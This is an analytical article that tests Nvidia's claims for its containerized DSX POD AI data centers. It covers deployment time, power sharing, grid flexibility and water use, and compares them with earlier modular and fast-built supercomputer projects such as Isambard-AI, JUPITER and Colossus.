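Software is easier to prepare in advance. Nvidia's *How to Validate an AI Factory Software Stack Ahead of Hardware Delivery* (3 December 2026) presents Mokka, a program that makes ordinary computers look like GPU machines to the software that manages them. Nvidia's standard monitoring command then reports four simulated GPUs without modification. A team can check that its drivers install, that the scheduler can identify which GPUs share a rack, and that the right alarm goes off when a GPU fails. Operators usually can't run these checks until the hardware arrives.

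Mokka imitates only the interfaces. It runs no GPU calculations and moves no data, so it cannot reveal a slow chip, a bad cable or a blocked coolant channel. It is equally useful to a team fitting out a conventional hall. If rehearsing with Mokka takes two weeks off commissioning, it does so for both kinds of installation, so that part of the gain does not come from using containers.

### One container or a whole site

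Fourteen days is plausible for a single container. A crew might need one day to place and anchor it, four to connect, fill and pressure-test the pipes, and three to connect power and networking. That would leave six for testing the computers. The schedule is tight, since waiting a week to replace a damaged part would push the work past 14 days.

But Nvidia also intends the design for sites of hundreds of megawatts. On its product page, Nvidia promises 14 days for "containers" at "prepared sites" but doesn't specify how many containers. If the figure applies to each container, a large site will take longer, and how much longer depends on how many containers the crews can start each day.

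A 40-foot container is a reasonable basis for estimating the lifting work. Tu (2026) reports in *Foxconn, TECO showcase factory-built infrastructure for AI data center expansion* that Foxconn and the motor maker TECO exhibited a modular data center of that size in October, but does not call it a DSX POD. A loaded container of this size can weigh up to about 30 tons, which is routine for a large mobile crane. Aligning it with foundation bolts and pipes takes longer than stacking it in a port. Suppose that one crane places six containers a day, and that each then needs four crew-days of pipe, electrical and network work.

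Placing one container a day, a 72-container site would need only four crews. The last container would be placed on day 72 and completed on day 85. At six a day, the site would need 24 crews, perhaps 120 people, and would be completed on day 25. Completing all 72 in 14 days would mean placing all of them on the first day, with 12 cranes, and then employing about 48 crews for six days. Few owners would pay for that, and few regions have that many pipefitters and electricians available at once.

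Even the slow version, at 85 days, takes less than half of Nvidia's six months. It could also meet the 14-day claim as Huang worded it, because the first container can produce tokens on day 14 while 58 others have yet to arrive. Conventional halls can also open in stages, so a fair comparison would use the date when half or all of the capacity is running.

Large sites are also more likely to have at least one late container. If each container has a 99% chance of being ready within its 14 days, and delays at one do not affect the others, the chance that all 72 are on time is 48%. At 90% each, it is about one in 2,000. One late container matters little for inference, since the other 71 can serve customers while technicians repair it. A training run meant to use every GPU has to wait for the slowest container or start without it.

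### What earlier output is worth

Nvidia's argument that earlier tokens mean earlier revenue fits some customers better than others. Nvidia says in a blog post that the number of tokens directly affects revenue for companies that sell AI output. Other businesses care more about the cost of each token. The case for speed is therefore clearest for a cloud company with customers waiting.

A simple formula gives the value of an earlier start:

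**Gain = days saved × megawatts × (daily revenue per megawatt − daily running cost per megawatt) − extra price of the containers**

Huang's estimate implies a value of $110,000 per megawatt per day. At that rate, the 24 weeks saved in the base example are worth $1.85 billion for a 100-megawatt site. Electricity hardly changes the result, because at $80 per megawatt-hour it costs only $1,920 per megawatt per day. Sales matter far more, since an operator who sells only half of its tokens gains about half as much.

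That calculation counts every day saved as an extra day of income, which is right if the chips become obsolete on a fixed date, for example when a better generation arrives. If they instead work for a fixed number of years after they start, the owner earns the same total but receives it sooner. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion. If the site earns at least that much over its life and the cost of capital is 8% a year, receiving $5 billion 24 weeks sooner is worth about $180 million, a tenth of the first figure.

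Most owners will fall somewhere between the two, since new chips lower the price of old chips' output without making it worthless. Divided among 72 containers, the range is about $2.6 million to $26 million each, which is the most extra a buyer should pay for the factory-built version. Even the low end could cover a good deal of steelwork and testing, and it will rise if sites become more expensive. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt* reports that Huang expects a gigawatt to cost $80–100 billion soon, up from $50–60 billion now.

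## Tests and estimates of power and water use

The links in Patrizio's article show that Nvidia made its power and water claims in a separate press release from the one on DSX POD. That release covers the whole DSX platform. The tests behind it ran in conventional data centers, and its water claims are estimates.

The power software should transfer most easily to a DSX POD because it controls racks rather than buildings. NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 among the machines the software supports. The water saving depends on the site's outdoor coolers, so an owner who connects the containers to evaporative cooling towers will save no water.

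### How MaxLPS shares a fixed supply

Data center designers usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once, which racks seldom do. During inference, a GPU draws the most power while it processes a prompt. It draws less while it generates the answer, because it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory, and even less between requests. The reserve protects the electrical system, but other racks cannot use the power that one rack leaves unused. In an example from NVIDIA's technical post on MaxLPS, 170 of a site's 540 kilowatts go unused, enough for another rack.

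DSX MaxLPS lets the racks share a power budget. Its main component, Dynamic Power Software, reads how much power each GPU uses. When some GPUs use less than their allowance, it raises the limits of others while keeping the total within the budget. It repeats this every few seconds, according to NVIDIA's overview of the system. Spikes that last milliseconds are too fast for the software, so the electrical hardware has to absorb them.

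MaxLPS also includes power profiles, which are GPU settings matched to a type of work. A chip uses a disproportionate amount of power to reach its last few percent of speed, so a modest cap can reduce power use by a larger percentage than it reduces output. The third component is the 45 °C cooling design, which leaves more of the site's electricity for computing.

Sharing power saves more in a large group. Suppose that each rack draws 130 kilowatts 40% of the time and 80 kilowatts otherwise, at random (these figures are invented). Seven racks would all peak together about 0.16% of the time. An operator who accepts a shortage at most 0.2% of the time would need 860 kilowatts, only 5.5% less than the racks' combined peak of 910. Among the 504 racks of a 72-container site, the highs and lows mostly cancel out, and the same rule saves about 21%. A DSX POD operator would therefore gain most by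 managing all the containers as one group on a common supply.

This only works if the racks peak at different times. Nvidia says that GPUs work in step during training and peak together, so it expects less headroom from training than from inference. It suggests that sites that do a lot of training leave some rack positions empty at first and fill them as the work shifts to inference.

With DSX PODs, the operator would carry out that plan in steps of seven racks. Nvidia's documentation lists a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts on its highest power setting. At that setting, 100 megawatts of computing power would supply 63 containers, and 40% more containers would bring the total to 88. The owner would have to plan space, pipes and network capacity for the extra 25 from the start, even if they arrive years later. Each container's own wiring and cooling would still have to handle full power, since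 any container might need it for a while.

### How the 30% and 40% claims relate

Nvidia claims that MaxLPS can produce the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power, and that it can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. These are nearly the same claim, because if a group of GPUs needs 30% less power for the same work, the original supply can run 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as many. A buyer can use the saving to reduce power, add GPUs, or do some of each, but cannot get both gains in full.

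The 40% figure is a projection for Vera Rubin. Nvidia's overview illustrates it with 400 GPUs per megawatt of site power, at a site that draws 1.1 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. Each megawatt therefore supplies 909 kilowatts for computing, enough for four racks at 227 kilowatts each, or 288 GPUs. Four hundred is 39% more, so Nvidia appears to be comparing against racks on the highest power setting. Nvidia notes beside the illustration that "Vera Rubin testing remains in progress".

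In Nvidia's own published results, MaxLPS lowered the power reserved for each GB200 NVL72 rack, which is two generations older than Vera Rubin, from 125 to 90 kilowatts while the racks ran the language model Kimi-K2.5. On Vera Rubin racks running DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the reserved power from 136 to 101 kilowatts. Nvidia says the racks maintained their throughput in both cases. The reductions of 28% and 26% make room for 39% and 35% more racks within the same power. The newer hardware therefore fell slightly short of both headline figures.

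The Vera Rubin test started at 136 kilowatts per rack, which is also far below the 227 kilowatts in the documentation. An operator who already reserves 136 kilowatts per rack has made much of the available saving, and should not expect a further 40% beyond what MaxLPS achieved from that starting point.

### What Nscale measured in Iceland

The Nscale test shows how much reserved power can differ from the electricity used. Nscale ran the test at its Iceland facility on GB300 NVL72 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, describes the company as backed by Nvidia. Nscale also rents out Nvidia's chips, so both firms benefit from a good result.

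The baseline gave each GPU a fixed share of the power budget, which allowed 140 GPUs at 1.89 kilowatts each, or 136 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack. With MaxLPS, Nscale ran 192 GPUs on the same budget. The first four rows below come from EconoTimes, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Fixed shares | With MaxLPS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power budget | 264.4 kW | 264.4 kW | none |
| GPUs | 140 | 192 | +37% |
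| Measured power | 166.2 kW | 198.9 kW | +20% |
| Tokens per second | 1,084,503 | 1,618,443 | +49% |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 7,746 | 8,429 | +9% |
| Energy per million tokens | 42.6 Wh | 34.1 Wh | −20% |

Output per GPU rose by 9%, which is odd because sharing power doesn't make a chip faster than it was with a full allowance. Nscale used the added GPUs to set up a third high-throughput inference instance (a running copy of a model, usually spread over several GPUs), while the output of each existing instance changed little. This probably explains the rise, since going from two equal instances to three would raise total output by 50%, almost exactly what Nscale measured. The number of GPUs rose by only 37%, so some of the original 140 were probably doing slower work or sitting idle.

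The 52 extra GPUs averaged about 10,300 tokens a second each, a third more than the baseline average. If Nscale had expanded every kind of work in proportion, total output would probably have risen by about 37%, which is the better figure for planning.

The 99th-percentile time to first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose by 17%, from 15.7 seconds to about 18.4. The median and the 75th percentile stayed within 5% of the baseline. Three more seconds wouldn't matter to a company that processes documents overnight, but for a chatbot's users, even the baseline wait of 15.7 seconds might be too long.

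The baseline was also easy to beat because it used only 63% of its power budget. The larger fleet used 75%, with its 192 GPUs averaging 1.04 kilowatts each against an equal share of 1.38. Nscale could have tried a simpler method, a fixed lower cap on every GPU, which Nvidia offers as a setting called MaxQ. A third run with MaxQ would show how much of the gain comes from moving power between GPUs and how much from reserving less for each.

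Lambda, another cloud company, reported a smaller gain. It ran 19 nodes in the power budget of 16, an increase of 19%, and got about 24% more tokens. Performance per watt rose by 23%. If Lambda based that figure on measured power, its energy per token fell by 19%, close to Nscale's 20%. Both results are well short of the claimed 30%, but neither company tested that claim directly, which would require holding the number of tokens constant and measuring the drop in power.

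Nvidia's *Inference power pilot* describes a test that operators can run themselves, comparing three unmanaged racks with four managed ones on the same power budget, 405 kilowatts for GB300. Each run lasts at least an hour and uses the same inference requests. The load must be heavy enough to strain the three racks, because otherwise both groups finish all the work and the fourth rack shows no benefit. Nvidia tells operators to treat 40% more computing "only as an experiment starting point".

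Such a pilot would be worth repeating on a finished POD, because Nscale used 192 GPUs, fewer than half of the 504 in one container, and an older type of rack. Nscale may soon be able to repeat the test on the right hardware, as it has switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 servers (Telecompaper, *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*). It could also test training, for which *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports benchmarks on 512 GPUs at a time.

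Dynamic Power Software is still a developer preview, and NVIDIA warns against using it in production outside an authorized collaboration. Buyers of the first PODs in early 2027 will need either such a collaboration or a finished version.

### Less power per token, more power in total

At Nscale, each token took 20% less energy, but the site's measured power use rose 20%. If a site with a 100-megawatt computing budget followed the same pattern, its average draw would rise from 63 to 75 megawatts. The site would produce far more tokens, and the local power company would have to supply about 108 gigawatt-hours more electricity a year.

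Nvidia presents MaxLPS as a way to get more output within a site's existing power limit. Total power use would fall only if the operator had a fixed amount of work and did not add GPUs.

Few operators have a reason to cut their power use while customers are waiting. Huang's revenue estimate of $110,000 per megawatt per day is more than 50 times the cost of the electricity. Cutting a 100-megawatt site's use by 30% would save roughly $58,000 a day. Using those 30 megawatts for more GPUs could bring in $3.3 million a day, before the cost of the GPUs. Even if Huang's estimate is several times too high, the operator will probably buy more GPUs.

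Without the efficiency gain, producing the same number of tokens would take more sites, grid connections and power plants. But "30% less power" refers to the power used per token, so an environmental report on a particular site should use the site's meter reading instead.

### Reducing load when the grid is short

DSX Flex is Nvidia software that lowers or moves a data center's electrical load in response to the grid. It turns a power company's request into a target for the site, such as a 25% cut for three hours. MaxLPS can then lower the limits on individual GPUs to meet that target. Nvidia argues that power companies will connect a flexible site sooner or allow it more megawatts, though this depends on local rules.

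Nvidia says an early DSX Flex trial cut a cluster's power use by up to 40% during simulated grid events. This matches a five-day test in December 2025 at a data center near London run by the cloud company Nebius. The test used 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the type in GB300 racks, and Conductor, software from the American startup Emerald AI. The researchers simulated more than 200 events, including lightning strikes and the jump in demand when football viewers boil kettles at half-time. Nvidia says the cluster met every target and could cut its power use by up to 40% in under a minute.

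*UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, by National Grid, the British power network company that took part, reports a more cautious reduction of "more than a third" in under a minute. Nvidia also mentions reductions lasting up to 10 hours. Particle.news' *UK Trial Shows AI Data Centers Can Cut Power on Demand*, a news summary, puts the 10-hour reduction at 10%, not the 40% that Nvidia's wording could suggest, and reports a 30% drop within 30 seconds.

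The critical jobs kept running at full speed, so the entire power cut came from the other jobs. Emerald's Sivaram told Adshead that the software can slow or pause work that isn't urgent, such as fine-tuning a model, or move jobs to another data center. The possible cut therefore depends on the mix of work. If critical jobs use half of a cluster's power, a 40% cut means reducing the power for everything else by 80%. If they use 70%, a 40% cut is impossible without slowing them. A site that mostly answers live users' questions would be able to cut much less power than one that trains models, unless it can send the questions elsewhere.

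Cutting a data center's power by 10% for 10 hours gives up as much energy as it would use in one hour at full load. Based on Huang's estimate, this would cost a 100-megawatt site about $460,000 if output fell in proportion to power and the operator couldn't make up the work later. The actual loss should be smaller, because GPUs are more efficient at lower power and a paused training job can resume. An operator might well accept such a loss a few times a year in return for an earlier grid connection.

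In a test in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, a cluster reduced its power use over 15 minutes, held a 25% cut for three hours and then returned to normal, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. Its power use did not exceed its earlier level afterwards, which matters to grid operators because a rush of delayed jobs could create a second peak just as the first one ends.

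The London test ran on Emerald's program, so it mainly supports the method. A test in Hillsboro, Oregon, included DSX Flex itself. The power company Portland General Electric sent the cluster the kind of commands it would send to a power plant, and the cluster cut its load by 20% in a freezing-rain scenario, according to a company announcement in Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*.

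The London cluster was small for a grid test. At the 1.89 kilowatts per GPU that Nscale budgeted, 96 GPUs would use about 180 kilowatts, and a 40% cut would free 73 kilowatts. A DSX POD has more than five times as many GPUs. A large site would also have to coordinate its cooling and electrical equipment, because a sudden drop of 40 megawatts at the wrong moment can itself disturb the grid. Particle.news reports that the partners plan a 100-megawatt flexible site in Virginia, which would test such cuts at a more useful scale.

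### Where the 54 million liters come from

A conventional cooling tower lets warm water fall through moving air, where part of it evaporates and cools the rest. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates and regularly drain some of the rest so that minerals don't build up. A dry cooler keeps the water sealed in, so none evaporates. The coolant in the loop near the chips is three quarters water and one quarter propylene glycol. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims that operators fill that loop once for the life of the facility.

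Nvidia estimates that a hypothetical two-gigawatt deployment with dry coolers would use 54 million fewer liters of water a day than one with cooling towers. That is what 360,000 people use at 150 liters each. The number appears to come from a baseline in the same Nvidia article, 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for cooling towers:

**2.6 million gallons × 3.785 liters × 2,000 megawatts ÷ 365 days ≈ 54 million liters a day**

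A two-gigawatt load uses 48 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the estimated saving is 1.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. The estimate is based on full power all year and a dry-cooled site that uses no water. For a single container at 1.4 megawatts, the saving would be about 38,000 liters a day.

Nvidia's baseline rate is plausible for a cooling tower. Evaporating a liter of water takes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour by evaporation alone takes roughly 1.5 liters. Towers use less water than this to the extent that they also lose heat by warming the air, and more because some water is drained. Commonly quoted rates for evaporative cooling run from 1.8 to 3 liters per kilowatt-hour, so Nvidia's baseline is modest by comparison.

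Nvidia's rate is high compared with what some large companies already achieve. Microsoft reported an average of 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour across its data centers in its 2024 fiscal year, because many of them need water for only part of the year. Against that average, the saving at two gigawatts would be about 14 million liters a day. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft expects its own waterless design to save more than 125 million liters per data center per year. That is about what a 48-megawatt data center would use in a year at 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour, or a 13-megawatt one at Nvidia's rate.

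The figure of 54 million liters is a fair estimate for an owner choosing between dry coolers and cooling towers, but it overstates the water savings for one who would otherwise have built a data center like Microsoft's recent ones.

### The cost in fans and hot-weather cooling

To carry away 1.4 megawatts with air that warms by 10 °C, the fans of one container's dry coolers have to move about 117 cubic meters of air a second. With typical values for air resistance and fan efficiency, this takes around 23 kilowatts, or 1.7% of the computing load. At two gigawatts, this adds up to 33 megawatts. The increase over cooling towers is smaller because they have fans too.

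Hot weather makes cooling harder. If the air can warm by only 5 °C instead of 10 °C, the fans have to move twice as much of it, and doubling the flow through the same cooler takes about eight times the power. Engineers avoid this by installing more coolers, which cost money and take up land. Above a certain outdoor temperature, they need chillers.

Ali Heydari, Nvidia's director of data center cooling, says the design has "zero water consumption" outside of perhaps 1% of the year (about 88 hours), when some climates might require chillers. Nvidia's documentation, however, says a site in Arizona may need supplementary cooling for much of the year and chillers during the worst heat, while one in Ireland may need supplementary cooling only in the hottest part of the year. If the supplementary cooling sprays water on the coolers, as some systems do, it reduces the water saving.

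A chiller typically uses a fifth to a quarter as much electricity as the heat it removes, so chillers handling the entire load of a 100-megawatt site would use 20 to 25 megawatts. Running them for 88 hours would add only about 0.2% to the site's annual electricity use, but the site would need that power on the hottest afternoons, when air conditioners also strain the grid. Dry cooling shifts some water use to power plants, many of which evaporate water. If dry cooling raised a site's electricity use by 5% and the power plant evaporated two liters per kilowatt-hour, the extra evaporation would offset 0.1 of the 1.12 liters saved per kilowatt-hour.

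The owner can reserve part of the grid connection for the chillers all year, or give that power to the GPUs and slow them down in a heat wave. Nvidia recommends designing the site so that power reserved for the worst hour can be used for computing the rest of the year. A DSX POD's owner has to make this choice while preparing the site, because the sizes of the dry coolers, chillers and electrical supply depend on it.

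## How earlier factory-built and fast-built data centers turned out

Customers have not yet received DSX PODs, so earlier projects are the closest test of Nvidia's 14-day estimate. Companies have been putting computers into containers for about twenty years, and since 2024 two European supercomputers have combined Nvidia GPUs, liquid cooling and prefabricated modules. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead filled an ordinary factory building with GPUs, far faster than the industry expected.

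### The containers of the 2000s

In October 2006 the American computer maker Sun Microsystems unveiled Project Blackbox. Sun planned to pack the equipment of a 10,000-square-foot data center into a standard shipping container and deliver it within a few weeks of an order, according to Channel Insider's *Sun’s Papadopoulos* (2006). The reasoning, according to Scientific American, was that engineers had to design every data center from scratch and install it one computer at a time, and demand was growing faster than they could build. Nvidia makes much the same argument for DSX POD.

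The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory in California, was the first customer to test a Blackbox. A crane set the 20-foot container, which weighed 10.6 metric tons, on a concrete pad. Its 252 servers raised the laboratory's scientific computing capacity by a third, according to Symmetry's *Computing center in a box*. The customer had to provide a flat surface, power, chilled water and a network connection, according to Robb's *Server Snapshots* (2007). Nvidia's requirements for a prepared site are much the same today. Sun designed the Blackbox for a far smaller load, about 200 kilowatts, which a single rack in a DSX POD may use.

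Sales of Sun's Blackbox started slowly. ServerWatch's *Sun Rebrands ‘Blackbox’* describes a launch with much fanfare, followed by little except a promotional tour. Sun began commercial shipments in early 2008, about 15 months after the unveiling, and renamed the product. An analyst writing for Forrester (2008) admitted that he or she had first thought it was a marketing idea, and wondered who would park a container outside a data center, where it would be less secure.

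In 2009 Google revealed that since 2005 it had been running a hall of 45 containers, each holding up to 1,160 servers. Also in 2009, Microsoft opened a data center near Chicago where trucks delivered containers of roughly 2,000 servers to the ground floor. Both companies later went back to building open halls.

The most likely reason is that large operators could get most of the benefit by putting prefabricated power and cooling units into an ordinary building, where technicians had room to move. Smaller companies, which might have bought a single container, increasingly rented cloud computing instead. Containers also saved little labor then, since a small crew could roll in a rack of air-cooled servers and plug it in. The potential labor savings are larger with liquid-cooled racks such as the NVL72, which take more work to install, some of which a factory can do.

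Repair needs have changed too, in a way that counts against containers. In 2007 James Hamilton, then an engineer at Microsoft, proposed that operators leave failed servers in place and replace the whole container once enough had failed. This made sense when servers were cheap. At Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, each of the 126 compute trays in a DSX POD represents roughly $550,000 of investment, so an owner will want technicians to reach a tray quickly when it fails.

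### Microsoft's and Amazon's modules for remote places

Containers remained in use in places that had no data center. Microsoft introduced the Azure Modular Datacenter in 2020 for military users, disaster relief and mines. The unit is about the size of a 40-foot shipping container and can use a satellite link or work without any connection. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a modular data center for the US Department of Defense in 2023. *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026) places both companies' modules at "the edge", the industry's term for computing close to where people use or collect the data.

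Edge modules have much lower power density than a DSX POD. AWS customers can fill their module with Outposts racks, which need at most about 15 kilowatts each, while a 200-kilowatt NVL72 needs about 13 times as much. The buyers' needs also differ. A military unit that wants some computing in a particular place may need only one container, whereas a DSX POD customer wants as many tokens as the site's power allows and might order 72 containers that have to work as one computer. Edge modules show that servers can travel and then run in rough conditions, but they are poor evidence about a 100-megawatt training site.

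### Bristol: 15 days for one cabinet, a year for the other twelve

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol in England, is the closest thing to a test of Nvidia's estimate. The university had no suitable building, so it housed the machine in a car park, using modules from the American manufacturer HPE.

On 11 March 2024 trucks delivered the module for the project's first phase in parts. A crew assembled it within 24 hours and started installing computers the next day. On 26 March the team switched on a liquid-cooled cabinet with 168 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins a CPU to a GPU, and repeated the factory's tests on all of them (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). Going from a bare concrete pad to a tested machine took 15 days. This account, which comes from the operator, is good evidence that 14 days is possible for a single unit.

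The unit was small, however, with a third as many GPUs as a DSX POD. The concrete work had started in late November, more than three months before the module arrived. The first outside users got access in June, about ten weeks after the machine passed its tests. The same module housed an air-cooled supercomputer, Isambard 3, which became fully operational only in January 2025, according to Alam, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*. Nvidia's definition counts only the time to the first tokens, so the count for the GPU cabinet would have ended in March.

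The second phase was more than thirty times as large, with 5,280 GPUs in 12 cabinets. According to the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025), builders broke ground on 3 June 2024 and were starting to power up the installed system a year later. The modules had arrived in November and the computers in March. The university launched the full machine in July 2025. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues had expected it to be in production by the end of 2024, within about 12 months of the contract, but it took 21 months.

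The university still considers this very fast. Its launch announcement, *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*, says such projects usually take four to five years, while *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* says three to five. In the second article, the university attributes the speed partly to working with suppliers early and doing tasks in parallel, which a conventional project could also do.

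For DSX POD, the most useful interval is the one between the computers' arrival in March and the launch in July. It lasted about four months, not far below the six that Nvidia gives for a conventional installation, because the Bristol team installed and commissioned the computers on site, inside factory-built modules. HPE can supply modules with everything already inside, but Alam and colleagues report that the team worked on site because of the project's scale and complexity. The four months could support Nvidia's case for factory assembly, since the work left on site was slow, but they could also be a warning, since an experienced supplier and its customer chose not to ship the large system complete.

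Much of the other trouble came from outside the modules. Bringing in more than four megawatts of power depended on local authorities, and some permits took longer than the team expected. The team also had to redesign the security to meet insurers' requirements, because the site was a car park rather than a guarded building. Crane work had to wait for suitable weather, since wind or rain can stop a crew from placing the sections and sealing them against water.

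### Jülich: racks tested in the factory, then partly emptied

JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, is at the Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research center in western Germany. An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion high-precision operations a second. Jülich had planned a multi-story building for it but dropped the idea when construction costs rose after the pandemic. Benedikt von St. Vieth, who was responsible for the construction, said containers were "faster and cheaper", according to Schöne in *Exascale computer Jupiter*.

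The French manufacturer Eviden assembled and delivered the data center's 52 units between January 2024 and March 2025, according to its own white paper, *Mission to JUPITER* (2025). Fourteen of the containers hold the 125 computer racks. If the racks used the site's maximum of 17 megawatts, each of the 14 would draw 1.2 megawatts, compared with about 1.4 for a DSX POD. So engineers already know how to power and cool a container at nearly the density of a DSX POD.

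Eviden tested the racks inside their containers at its factory in Angers, as Nvidia's partners intend to do. For the trip to Jülich, however, its workers removed the compute blades, which hold the processors, and shipped them separately while sensors recorded temperature and vibration. Eviden says it did this "to ensure safe transport". Workers put the blades back at Jülich.

If a DSX POD manufacturer decided it was too risky to ship the compute trays in place and removed them first, as Eviden did, a crew would have to reinstall all 126. At an illustrative half hour per tray, that would take one crew 63 hours, or about eight working days. Two crews could still meet a 14-day schedule, but they would have little time left to deal with faults. They would also have to repeat most of the factory's connection tests, so there would be much less reason to run those tests at the factory.

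JUPITER also ran late. Officials had hoped to celebrate its start in November 2024, then spoke of Easter 2025. By the spring the racks were fully equipped, and the plan was to begin trial operation and then run acceptance tests from about May, as Schöne reported in *Jülich supercomputer Jupiter starts trial operation*. JUPITER was inaugurated in September 2025, ten months after the original date and about six months after the last modules arrived. A year later, *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) described the machine as still completing its build-up phase, with about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes open to the researchers.

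Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was underused even after it was finished. TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026) attributes this mainly to slow approval procedures for companies that want to use it, and also mentions technical malfunctions and a shortage of specialists. A commercial operator would not have the same approval problem, but it would still need specialists.

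Other manufacturers now sell similar modules for AI. The Chinese company Huawei offers prefabricated power, water cooling and computing units for racks of 50 kilowatts and more. Huawei says they cut a construction project from 18 months to about 12, according to クラウド Watch's *18か月の工期を約12か月に* (2026), a sponsored article on a Japanese news site. This is a sales promise, but it covers the whole build, so it is more useful to a buyer than a figure for installation alone, and a saving of a third is much easier to believe than one of 92%.

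### Colossus and the six-month baseline

Nvidia's comparison of 14 days with six months depends equally on both figures. The best-known fast build suggests that a company with enough money and staff can build in less than six months.

xAI built the first part of its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. On 2 September Musk wrote that the team had brought 100,000 H100 GPUs online that weekend and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Fortune (2024), which printed the post, added that xAI had selected the site only in June. The two statements do not fit together, because 122 days before that weekend was the beginning of May. measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, says the cluster came online in July. If the count ended on 22 July, when Musk announced the start of training, it began in late March. June was probably when the public learned of the site, and xAI must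 have been at work there earlier.

Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) describes the 122 days as running from conception to completion. In a press release reprinted by TechPowerUp, Nvidia says that it and xAI built the facility and the computer in that time, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both numbers come from the builders and are plausible, but the 122 days have no firm starting date.

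The 19 days from the first rack's arrival to the start of training also don't cover the whole installation, since training can start on part of a cluster. If training began on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July, and the whole cluster was online about 60 days after that. Each rack held 64 GPUs, so crews installed about 1,560 racks, an average of 26 a day. Working in a conventional hall, they did in two months what Nvidia says takes about six months, at a scale equal to nearly 200 DSX PODs by number of GPUs.

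This was possible partly because xAI used an existing building. Musk had heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months, so he looked for an empty building and found a former Electrolux appliance factory, according to *Colossus (supercomputer)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that xAI also relied heavily on portable gas generators instead of waiting for enough grid power. The generators drew objections in an area that already failed federal air-quality standards, and few European cities would allow a data center to rely on them this way.

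The computers came in standard pieces. "The rack, not the room, became the unit of design," as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* puts it. Each liquid-cooled rack had its own coolant distribution unit, and the racks stood in groups of eight with 512 GPUs, almost exactly the number in a DSX POD. Colossus was thus also partly factory-built, but without the container. xAI then added another 100,000 GPUs in roughly 92 days, longer than the 60 or so days the first set of racks seems to have taken, even though the crews now had practice.

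| Project | Plan or usual time | Result | Work left for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, first phase | Users in May or June 2024 | Tests complete 15 days after delivery; users in June 2024 | Assembling the module and installing one GPU cabinet |
| Isambard-AI, full system | Production by the end of 2024 | Launch in July 2025 | Installing and commissioning 12 cabinets |
| JUPITER | Start in November 2024 | Inauguration in September 2025 | Reinstalling the blades, then full-system tests |
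| Colossus, first 100,000 GPUs | 18–24 months for a new data center | 122 days, by the builders' count | Converting a factory and installing about 1,560 racks |

For a customer like xAI, then, a DSX POD might save a few weeks of installation rather than five and a half months. Most customers have more to gain, because they can't hire crews on that scale or get Nvidia's engineers to join them, and a DSX POD needs neither.

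The H100 racks in Memphis were also easier to start up than the more tightly linked NVL72. According to Lockwood's *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), Microsoft had its first GB200 NVL72 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained on such racks until December 2025, or February 2026 if partial use doesn't count. Training and testing a model account for much of that gap.

### Cost, repair and the next generation of chips

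Both European projects had reason to think modules were cheaper, and Eviden says constructing or converting a building would have cost far more. But neither project published a price for the modules alone, and the totals don't show whether they saved money. Isambard-AI cost more than £200 million for the hardware, modules and plant, or about £37,000 per GPU. JUPITER's manufacturer was to receive €273 million, or less than €12,000 per GPU. The modules can't explain this threefold difference, which must come mostly from the terms on which each buyer got its computers, and perhaps from what each contract included.

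Isambard-AI's hardware cost about £40 million per megawatt, close to the $50 million implied by Huang's estimate for an AI factory. When chips take up most of the budget, even a large saving on the housing changes the total very little, so the financial case for a DSX POD depends on how much time it saves.

The builders have said more about how to repair these machines than about how long repairs take. In Bristol, drip-free couplings let a technician remove a blade while the rest of the system runs. Supermicro, which supplied many of the Colossus servers, describes coolant couplings that can be undone with one hand, after which the trays slide out for service. Both designs would work in a container as well as in a hall. But the Bristol cooling plant has almost no spare equipment apart from its circulation pumps, so one failure there could stop many racks. Alam and colleagues call this lack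 of spare equipment typical of sites with so many GPUs.

The record on upgrades is more encouraging. HPE designed Bristol's first module for air-cooled CPUs, then adapted it to hold the liquid-cooled GPU cabinet as well. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say operators commonly reuse such modules after 5 to 10 years. Jülich has an empty double container for future computers and six empty ones for power equipment. Ordinary buildings can also become outdated. In late 2022 Meta wrote off $1.34 billion of data center work so that it could redesign for the heat of AI chips, according to *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

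A DSX POD is tailored more closely to its hardware than any of these modules, because Nvidia laid it out for seven racks of one model. An owner who wants the next generation may find it simpler to replace the whole container, and would then have a used one to sell.

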